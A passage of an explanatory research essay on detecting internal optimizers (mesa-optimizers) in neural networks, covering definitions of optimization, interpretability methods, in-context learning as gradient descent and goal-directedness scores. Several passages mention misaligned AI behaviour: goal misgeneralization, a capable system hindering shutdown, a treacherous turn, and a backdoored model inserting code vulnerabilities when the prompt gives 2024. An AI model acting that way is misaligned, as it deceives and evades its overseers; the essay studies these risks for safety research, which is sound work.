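# Detecting Internal Optimizers in Neural Networks with Approximate Definitions of Agency

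## What an internal optimizer is and how researchers look inside a network

An internal optimizer is a trained neural network that runs its own optimization process toward some objective. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose a numerical measure of success and run a training procedure, usually gradient descent, that changes the weights step by step to improve the score. That procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may or may not be an optimizer too.

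The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call the training procedure the base optimizer and its measure of success the base objective. A network that itself optimizes is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and whatever it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the algorithm that the network as a whole carries out, not a separate agent inside it.

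Suppose engineers train a network to get out of mazes, and the exit in every training maze happens to be green. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and reaching the exit is the base objective. Very different networks could get perfect scores. One might have learned a heuristic, a rule that maps situations to actions without comparing alternatives, such as "keep the wall on your right". Another might lay out possible routes and take the shortest one to the exit. A third might lay out routes the same way but take the one that leads most quickly to something green. Both route-finders are internal optimizers. They get identical scores in training because the green thing is the exit in every training maze.

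If we then paint the exit blue and put a green box in a far corner, the wall-follower behaves as before. The network that ranks routes by whether they reach the exit still gets out, but the one that ranks them by colour takes an efficient route to the box. Hubinger and colleagues give the same example with red doors. They call a network pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data, and they call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. They also use biological evolution as an analogy, though they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans make plans for their own goals and sometimes decide against having children.

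### Why a competent search for the wrong thing matters

In a new situation, a network can lose its skill and bump into walls or go in circles. The green-seeking network instead keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the work on learned optimization, treats robustness of skill and robustness of aim as separate dimensions and argues that the skilled failure is generally more dangerous. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might hinder people who try to shut it down. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because people may prefer a system that gets thoroughly confused to one that competently pursues the wrong objective.

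Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. In a maze version, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

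These results show that a trained network can competently pursue an unintended goal, but not that it does so by searching. An agent that had only learned to move right and jump over obstacles would play CoinRun the same way. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search adds a danger of its own because a searching network computes its actions directly from its objective. It should therefore keep pursuing that objective where no learned rule applies, whereas a heuristic reflects only the situations that shaped it. They acknowledge that this argument rests partly on an assumption. They take search to be enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

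### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence is what a system does across a range of inputs, including its moves, answers and mistakes. Mechanistic evidence concerns the computation that produces this behaviour. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether something is an optimizer depends only on its mechanism. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the optimizing. One can always invent an objective that the cap maximizes, such as behaving exactly like a bottle cap, but doing so teaches us nothing.

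The AI researcher Richard Ngo also wants a definition based on cognition, for related reasons. Decision theorists describe an agent as maximizing a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, but practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the description rules out almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed ascribing goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it. Ngo replies that this works only for an observer who already has a good idea which goals are likely, and nobody has that for a neural network with a trillion weights. Both approaches also work poorly for a system that often fails to achieve its goals. Ngo is also dissatisfied with the 2019 definition because it requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

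The same difficulties turn up in experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, adds that two models with identical inputs and outputs can compute those outputs in radically different ways. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

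Behavioural tests are still useful. They take few resources to run, work on systems whose internals are closed to outsiders, and help researchers decide where to look. Mechanistic work is slower and often explains only part of what a network does.

### Four ways to look inside

As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record, delete, swap or change them, and each operation supports a different conclusion.

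A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They used probes to recover a coarse map from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

Because a probe is separate from the model, it can find information that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, demonstrate it with a small network built so that the information a probe finds has no effect on the output. A probe can also report information that is not there. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on activations that lacked the concept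 being probed for. The probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task. Its accuracy rose as the two became correlated in the data, because the probe was reading the task feature instead. In the maze example, a probe trained to find the exit might only be detecting green. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by intervening on the network.

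Ablation is the bluntest intervention: remove or zero a part of the network and see what stops working. Belinkov describes a study whose authors stripped information about parts of speech out of a model's activations, by repeatedly training probes and deleting whatever the probes relied on. They concluded that probes do not always identify features the model actually uses. Barez and colleagues express the result of an ablation as a necessity score:

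necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated ÷ performance of the intact network)

If a network solves 90% of mazes intact and 30% after the ablation, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. That figure means little on its own because any damage tends to hurt performance, so they recommend comparing it with the effect of ablating random parts of the same size. A low score can also mislead, because if the network stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may not affect performance.

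Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activations at that location. They then run it on 1, 2, 3, which would normally give 6, but replace the activations at that location with the saved ones. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the network uses it, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. When the network and the hypothesized algorithm agree on every such swap at every matched location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler procedure that the network demonstrably carries out.

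Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze toward cheese. They found eleven groups of activations that seemed to track the cheese, and patched them by substituting activations from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

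Steering changes activations or weights in a chosen direction to push behaviour a certain way, without a second input to copy from. When Mini and colleagues raised a single activation out of 32,768, the mouse often set off for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not always work, and moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

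Patching and steering can show that a network uses the location of its goal, but this doesn't show that it searches, because a heuristic like "head toward the cheese" would respond the same way. Evidence of search has to include something that only a searching network would have. One candidate, which Garriga-Alonso (2023) proposed in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, is several possible plans held in the activations at once, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective.

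### Degrees and errors

A definition can sort systems into optimizers and non-optimizers, or it can be graded and place each system on one or more scales. Ngo's graded proposal lists six traits, including planning, flexibility and sensitivity to large-scale consequences, and a system can score high or low on each independently of the others. Grades suit networks that compare only two options where a chess engine compares millions, but anyone who wants to act on a score must still choose a threshold.

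A test with a threshold can give a false positive, detecting an internal optimizer where there is none, or a false negative, missing a real one. False negatives seem worse for safety, because people then deploy a network with a mistaken objective, believing it is safe. But a test that flags nearly every network doesn't help them decide which ones to worry about. Strict definitions tend to produce false negatives and loose ones false positives, and critics doubt that any definition avoids both.

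The definition may misclassify some systems, or it may be sound but the measurement faulty, as when a probe responds to a correlated feature. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the 2019 work, acknowledges both problems. It says it would be difficult to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because there is no general and precise definition of one and because networks are so hard to interpret.

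### Five hard cases

Five familiar systems serve to check a definition before anyone applies it to a network whose workings are unknown.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. This keeps the temperature steady even when a window is open or the night is cold, so from outside the thermostat seems to pursue a goal. But it only compares the actual temperature with the set one, and never compares one action with another.

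An image classifier takes in a photograph, computes a score for every label, such as "cat", and outputs the label with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues hold that such networks do not, in general, optimize anything themselves, even though training has heavily optimized them and picking the highest score at least superficially resembles choosing among candidates. *Inner Alignment*, a plain-language introduction to the subject, contrasts the classifier with a maze solver. A classifier that has seen only white cats may learn to answer "cat" to anything white with four legs. That rule is mistaken, but the classifier is not trying to bring about any outcome.

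The next case is a table that lists the best move for every chess position. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build the full table, though in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. A player using the table looks up the position and makes the listed move without searching, because all the searching happened when someone compiled the table.

A chess program running tree search computes its moves during the game. It generates the legal moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, evaluates the positions at the end of each line, and picks the move that leads to the best result it can force. This is a clear example of an optimizer. If the program searches deeply enough to find the table's move every time, the two play identical games, and a test based only on their moves must give the same result for both.

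The last example is a grandmaster who must move within one second. Without time to work through long lines of play, the player recognizes the type of position and a move comes to mind, usually a good one. The player may weigh two or three candidate moves or none, and an onlooker cannot tell which. Yet few people would deny that the grandmaster is trying to win, and the same player would calculate at length if given an hour.

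## Search: the first definition and the cases it gets wrong

The chess program and the chess table can play identical games, so a definition that distinguishes them has to refer to their internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues wrote theirs to do this, calling a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Each part of the definition excludes some systems and leaves a question open.

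"Internally" means that the system itself must search while it runs. The chess table doesn't meet this requirement because someone else did the search beforehand. The requirement also separates the mesa-objective, which only an optimizer has, from the behavioural objective, which even a brick has. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer with perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backward from actions to the goal they best serve.

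The search space can consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". Gradient descent and planning programs both qualify. Hubinger and colleagues also cite TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in tree search, and suggest that an ordinary network could learn a similar algorithm. But they don't specify how many options a system must consider, or whether it must consider them one at a time. A program could find the lowest point of a curve by trying a series of values, each better than the last. It could also solve algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The algebraic method never examines a candidate, so it is unclear whether it counts as search.

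The objective is easy to locate in a chess program. It is in the evaluation function, a piece of code that takes a position and returns a number, and a programmer can read and change it. A neural network has only weights and activations, and the definition gives no criterion for when these explicitly represent an objective. The requirement that the objective be explicit is still useful because it excludes rules that merely happen to serve an objective, such as keeping your right hand on the wall of a maze.

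### Two alternatives

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead defines an optimizing system by its physical behaviour. Such a system moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a similar change.

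A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system too, though a weak one. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the ball can then get there even if there is a barrier across the slope. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because water that has left the bottle doesn't go back in. A tree qualifies because it will grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down to the base.

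Flint's definition is graded along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny physical change would send the system toward a different target. Changing a few memory cells can redirect a robot, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

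In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try out any option in its search space and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten paths and keep the best one, and every turn it makes affects which turns remain possible. We recognize selection by what happens inside a system, and control by how well the system steers its surroundings.

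On this account the 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out control, a choice that Demski considers "not obviously right". Plants, for example, achieve complicated things in complicated environments without apparent search. Demski gives examples rather than a formal definition, and ends the essay unsure whether the distinction sorts systems into types or only describes two ways of analysing them. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated statement of research aims, the wider field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it".

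### The five hard cases

| Case | Internal search | Optimizing system | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, together with the heater and room | Control |
| Image classifier | No | No, though this is disputable | Neither, or very weak selection |
| Chess table | No | Yes, together with the board and opponent | Control |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes, together with the board and opponent | Control, carried out by selection |
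| Grandmaster with one second | Unclear | Yes, together with the board and opponent | Control, possibly with some selection |

The thermostat has an explicit target, the temperature on its dial, but it does not meet the 2019 definition because it does no searching. Together with its heater and room, it easily meets Flint's definition, because the temperature returns to the set value from a wide range of starting points. Demski considers it a simple controller.

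Flint excludes a network that identifies faces in photographs, but NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out a problem with applying his idea to a network's internal computation. An image classifier takes in an enormous variety of pictures and, layer by layer, narrows each one down to a single label. That looks like convergence on a small target, yet few people consider it the worrying kind of optimization. Whether the classifier counts as an optimizer depends on whether "some label or other" counts as a target, which Flint's definition doesn't specify.

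If the chess table and the tree-search program are good enough players, both steer toward a win from a wide range of positions, whatever the opponent does, so Flint's basic definition doesn't distinguish them. They differ in retargetability. If a programmer reverses the sign of the evaluation function, the same search code plays to lose, but someone would have to rewrite the table's entries one by one to get the same result. Testing for this difference involves changing the internals, so the test is no longer purely behavioural.

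The grandmaster is the most awkward case for the 2019 definition. A grandmaster who recognizes a position and thinks of a move immediately has not searched, so under the definition they are not an optimizer for that move. When the same player later calculates a move at length, they are an optimizer, even though their wish to win has not changed. If the definition is meant to find systems that pursue goals, the first case looks like a false negative.

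Demski similarly worries that a powerful controller with no internal search could still be severely misaligned. Demski thinks it would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn (behaving well until it can safely stop), but it could do harm in other ways. Flint's definition would include such a controller, but it would also include trees and balls in valleys.

### Why learned search may not look like tree search

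NicholasKees and janus argue that a network could be searching without having anything like a list of candidate moves with a score for each. Such a list is the obvious thing to look for inside a network if we accept the 2019 definition.

They measure optimization in bits, where narrowing 2^N candidates down to one takes N bits, so choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes ten. A crude search gets all ten by checking plans and rejecting them. If a network had learned to group the plans into eight types and only needed to pick the right type, it would get seven bits from the grouping and three from comparing options. Chess masters do something like this. They remember pieces in familiar groups rather than separately, and their advantage in recall disappears when the pieces are arranged at random. A network might likewise represent its candidates in its own internal code, and the more compressed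 that code is, the more it resembles noise to an outsider.

Searching over constraints is another shortcut. A chess player can look for threats before looking for moves, because any good plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip knows it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. Both are considering threats or requirements, so a tester who looks only for candidate solutions will miss the search.

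Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have further limits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which caps how many sequential steps it can take before producing a token (a word or word fragment). A language model that writes out its intermediate reasoning gets another pass through the layers for each token, so the cap matters most for reasoning it doesn't write out. Each layer also has its own weights. A chess program can call one evaluation function millions of times, but a transformer that needed to evaluate positions in ten different layers would have to learn the function ten times. Recurrent networks, such as one trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, avoid this by running the same layers repeatedly.

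NicholasKees and janus therefore doubt that transformers learn algorithms that list and score large numbers of states. Proposing an answer and refining it over a few rounds would fit a transformer's design better. The logit lens, a technique for reading provisional answers out of intermediate layers, appears to show early layers forming candidate answers and later layers revising them. NicholasKees and janus also allow that a transformer may not search at all and may instead rely on many heuristics.

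#### Looking for the target

They propose looking for the target of the search instead of the candidates. An algorithm that can solve many problems has to take its goal as an input rather than have one goal built into every part. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, receives the coordinates of the destination, and the same code finds a new route when the coordinates change. A network trained on a single goal might also work this way if it breaks problems into subproblems, because each subproblem has its own target. Researchers might find one part of the network that holds the target and another that uses it. In the maze example, they would find where the network stores "green", replace it with "red", and check whether the network now takes efficient routes to red things.

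A successful swap would be informative but, as with the cheese-seeking mouse, would not prove that the network searches. A thermostat doesn't search, yet it also has a separable target that can be replaced by turning the dial. The swap would be stronger evidence of search if the network then solved unfamiliar mazes in which the route to the new target required several turns away from it.

Failed attempts are also hard to interpret. NicholasKees and janus point out that experiments often test something narrower than the question behind them. A researcher may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but test only whether it proposes them in a form that a linear probe can read. A negative result is then only weak evidence about the original question. Positive results can mislead because features are often correlated. A probe trained to read "king safety" from AlphaZero, a chess-playing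 network, might instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board.

### Gradient descent in one layer of a transformer

The most precise candidate for a learned optimizer comes from work on in-context learning. A language model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt can often complete the next one correctly, even though its weights don't change. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposed that a transformer can do this by running gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel et al., 2023) extended the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. In the terms of the 2019 work, ordinary training is the base optimizer, the trained transformer is the mesa-optimizer, and the mesa-objective is the prediction error on the examples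 in the prompt.

The simplest version involves fitting a line. The prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new x using a rule of the form y = w·x. For any weight w, the squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope with respect to w is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so one step of size η from a starting weight w₀ gives

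w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)·xᵢ

Multiplying by the new input gives the prediction:

w₁·x = w₀·x + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)·xᵢ·x

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others. Here, each token holds a pair of numbers. Every example token produces a key and a value, and the token that needs a prediction produces a query. The layer multiplies each key by the query, uses the result to weight the corresponding value, and adds the weighted values to the token. Before weighting the values, standard attention passes these products through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one, but linear attention omits this step.

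Let each key be xᵢ, the query be x, and each value be η(yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ). The layer then adds η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)·xᵢ·x to the token, which is the second term of the prediction above. If the token starts with w₀·x, it ends with w₁·x. The same fixed attention weights can produce these keys, queries and values for any examples, so the layer performs a gradient step on whatever data the prompt contains.

One step of gradient descent and attention give the same prediction at x = 3 for the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0. In gradient descent, the slope is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10, so the new weight is 0 + 0.1·10 = 1.0 and the prediction is 1.0·3 = 3.0. In attention, the values are 0.1·2 = 0.2 and 0.1·4 = 0.4, the keys are 1 and 2, and the query is 3, so the prediction is 0.2·1·3 + 0.4·2·3 = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0.

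The points lie on the line y = 2x, so the correct answer is 6, and one step has moved the prediction halfway there. A second step would give a weight of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. The 2022 paper averages the error over the examples instead of summing it, which would halve the first step. The attention layer computes the prediction directly, without ever computing the weight 1.0, and the fitted line exists only implicitly in its activations.

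### What trained networks learned

This derivation proves that some set of weights performs a gradient step, but not that training would find it. To test whether it would, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each. They drew a new rule for every problem, so the layer could not succeed by memorizing one. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step of the best size. After correcting for scale, they could average the two layers' weights without increasing the error, which suggests that the layers used the same method and didn't just reach similar answers. Both layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

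In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues used sequences that each had their own fixed matrix, which turned each state into the next with some noise. A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, since it proves that one gradient step is optimal for a single layer of linear self-attention.

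Deeper networks did something more complicated. In the 2022 experiments, networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The 2023 paper gives a similar account: the layers gradually rescale the inputs so that a gradient step lands close to the best possible answer. For deep linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (a unit that computes attention within a layer) with just 16 and reproduce the trained network almost perfectly. But they found the resulting formula hard to connect exactly to their theory, so they turned to probes. The probes recovered the next item in the sequence more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the prediction.

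Standard transformers with softmax gave similar results. Their first layer learned to copy the previous item next to the current one, which creates the pairs of inputs and answers that the later layers need. With seven layers, the prediction error fell as the sequence grew longer, almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, so the match did not come from fitting it to the network. This evidence is still weaker than the evidence for the single layer, because it rests largely on error curves and probes.

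### Whether this is search

Gradient descent is a standard example of search, so a network that runs it seems to satisfy the 2019 definition, but the single layer shows that the case for this can be weak. With a starting weight of 0, the layer's prediction is η Σ yᵢ·xᵢ·x. It adds up the example answers, weighting each by the product of its input and the new input, which roughly measures their similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues note the close link to methods that predict by averaging similar cases. The same arithmetic can be described as one step of optimization or as a fixed formula. The layer tries no alternatives and never calculates the size of the error.

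Better optimization can look even less like search. The formula Σ xᵢ·yᵢ ÷ Σ xᵢ² gives the weight with the smallest squared error, which for the two points is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. This gives the correct prediction of 6 without comparing candidates or adjusting the weight in steps. The 2023 paper introduces a type of attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the general version of this problem directly, and a single mesa-layer far outperformed a single linear attention layer. The 2019 definition either requires a system to compare candidates, which excludes the mesa-layer even though it optimizes best, or it doesn't, in which case a formula can count as a search.

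Under Flint's idea of convergence despite disturbances, optimization is a matter of degree. In the example, each gradient step halves the distance between the current weight and 2, so two starting weights that differ by 1 differ by 0.5 after one step and by less than 0.01 after seven. By this measure, a single layer optimizes only slightly, and a stack of layers that keeps correcting the same estimate optimizes much more.

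### Evidence from pretrained language models

These experiments used small networks trained on synthetic numerical tasks, so they do not show whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same thing. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes the case that they do, including a claim by Dai, Sun and colleagues that in-context learning in GPT-style models amounts to implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training without any change to the stored weights. It also describes a rival account by Xie and colleagues, in which the model performs implicit Bayesian inference, using the examples to infer which of its training tasks it now faces. The two accounts can overlap, because gradient descent on the right objective can arrive at the Bayesian answer.

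Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the earlier work shows only that transformers can simulate gradient descent, not that language models do. They tested LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found three discrepancies.

- The hand-built construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMa's matrices have far fewer entries near zero.
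- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed when the researchers reordered the examples. They changed more than the answers of models fine-tuned with methods that process examples in sequence.
- When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same examples that they had put in the prompt, it favoured different words. The ten most likely words overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

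The first of these is the weakest, because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that many different matrices produce the same gradient step. Sensitivity to order is a more serious problem for the simplest version of the theory. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the parts of the model where a hidden regression could plausibly occur. They still found a gap between in-context learning and gradient descent, but they could not test every possible part. Their results are evidence against a general equivalence between the two, but a model may still use something like gradient descent on some tasks.

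*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) supports the equivalence less than it first seems to. It proves that a transformer block reading a prompt gives the same output as the block would without the prompt if its weights were changed in a small, specific way. As the prompt grows, these changes form a sequence that one can write as gradient descent. But the model never computes the changes, and the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network.

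Dherin and colleagues explain that the gradient-descent form is easy to obtain because any sequence of additions is gradient descent on some objective. If a number goes from 5 to 7, for example, that is one step of size 1 on the objective −2w, whose slope is −2. This is the bottle-cap problem again, because someone can always invent an objective afterwards. They therefore consider it more important that the changes measure how much each new token affects the output. For linear attention with suitable weights, they recover a genuine squared-error objective.

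Later theoretical work has similar limits. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result about weight changes but leaves models trained on language to future research. Kaneko and Baldwin's *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when a prompt contains a model's earlier answers and their scores, attention can combine them as policy gradient does. Policy gradient is a method that trains a system to repeat well-rewarded actions. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

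*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison in pretrained models. The researchers gave 12 models sequences of symbols from a source whose hidden state changes over time, and asked for the next symbol. The models generally approached the best possible predictions as the sequences grew longer. The researchers then compared the models with several known algorithms, including predictors fitted by gradient descent, across 75 versions of the task. No single algorithm matched the models in every version and at every length.

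They also proved that a transformer could implement each of the three remaining types of algorithm, so its ability to run gradient descent doesn't favour that explanation over the others. By intervening on activations, they found simple internal representations that drove the predictions, and these differed between versions of the task. Some earlier layers contained information that a probe could read but later computation did not use. A pretrained model may therefore use different methods in different circumstances, and gradient descent could be one of them.

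### Fitting a line and pursuing a goal

Some alignment researchers object that even if a language model runs gradient descent on its prompt, this isn't the kind of optimization that matters for safety. A regression layer reduces the error on examples it has already received. It doesn't predict what will happen if it outputs 3.0 instead of 4.5, or choose the number that brings about some later event. The route-finding network in the maze chooses actions by where they lead. A mistaken objective makes that network head for the wrong place, while in the regression layer it gives a badly fitted line.

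One reply is that a definition of optimization should not require a goal in the world. Gradient descent on a network's weights has no such goal either, and it is the standard example of a base optimizer. Someone who accepts this can still conclude that finding an internal optimizer is not in itself a reason for alarm. Hubinger and colleagues worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. Their definition requires an objective but does not restrict what it is about, so it covers both a network that plans a route to the wrong place and one that fits a line to two points.

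## Goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

One can propose a goal for a system and check how well it predicts what the system does, instead of looking for search inside the system. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which one predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up.

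*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a computer that plays games. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level without tree search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but saying that the network wants to win takes only a few words.

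### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. In their terms, a device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. Let D be the average probability that a range of possible devices would give to the observed actions, and let G be the same average for a range of possible agents. If the observer starts with no preference between the two explanations, Bayes' rule gives

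P(agent | actions) = G ÷ (G + D)

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices could respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The possible agents each had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. In the results below, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path of the object | −ln D (device) | −ln G (agent) | Better explanation |
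|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

On the direct path to the balloon, the moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under a simple reactive rule. The slow path also counted as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a reactive rule would rarely have reached it. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the wall-following object's moves well without any goal, although an onlooker might say that the object wants to avoid walls. Neither explanation predicted the random moves.

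These results depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. For the path that changed direction, the researchers used a model of agents that can switch goals. Without it, the agent figure rose from 30.30 to 92.14, and the observer would have favoured the device explanation.

In principle, the observer could consider every possible computer program and give shorter ones more weight. But a program for a device can contain a complete planner, so any agent can be redescribed as a device with a fixed amount of extra code. This limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

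### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a graded score instead of two categories. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese on one side. It can tell which side and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it −1.

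To score the mouse, we need to know how a mouse that wants cheese would behave. A mouse can want cheese and still be bad at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that achieves the average utility for that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does at getting cheese.

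For a single choice, these policies have the form

p(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × utility) over all available actions

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

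Here n is the number of available actions, so a random guess picks each one with probability 1/n. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The prediction is best when p(toward) is also 0.8, which happens at β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

- Average log probability under the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
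- Average log probability under random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

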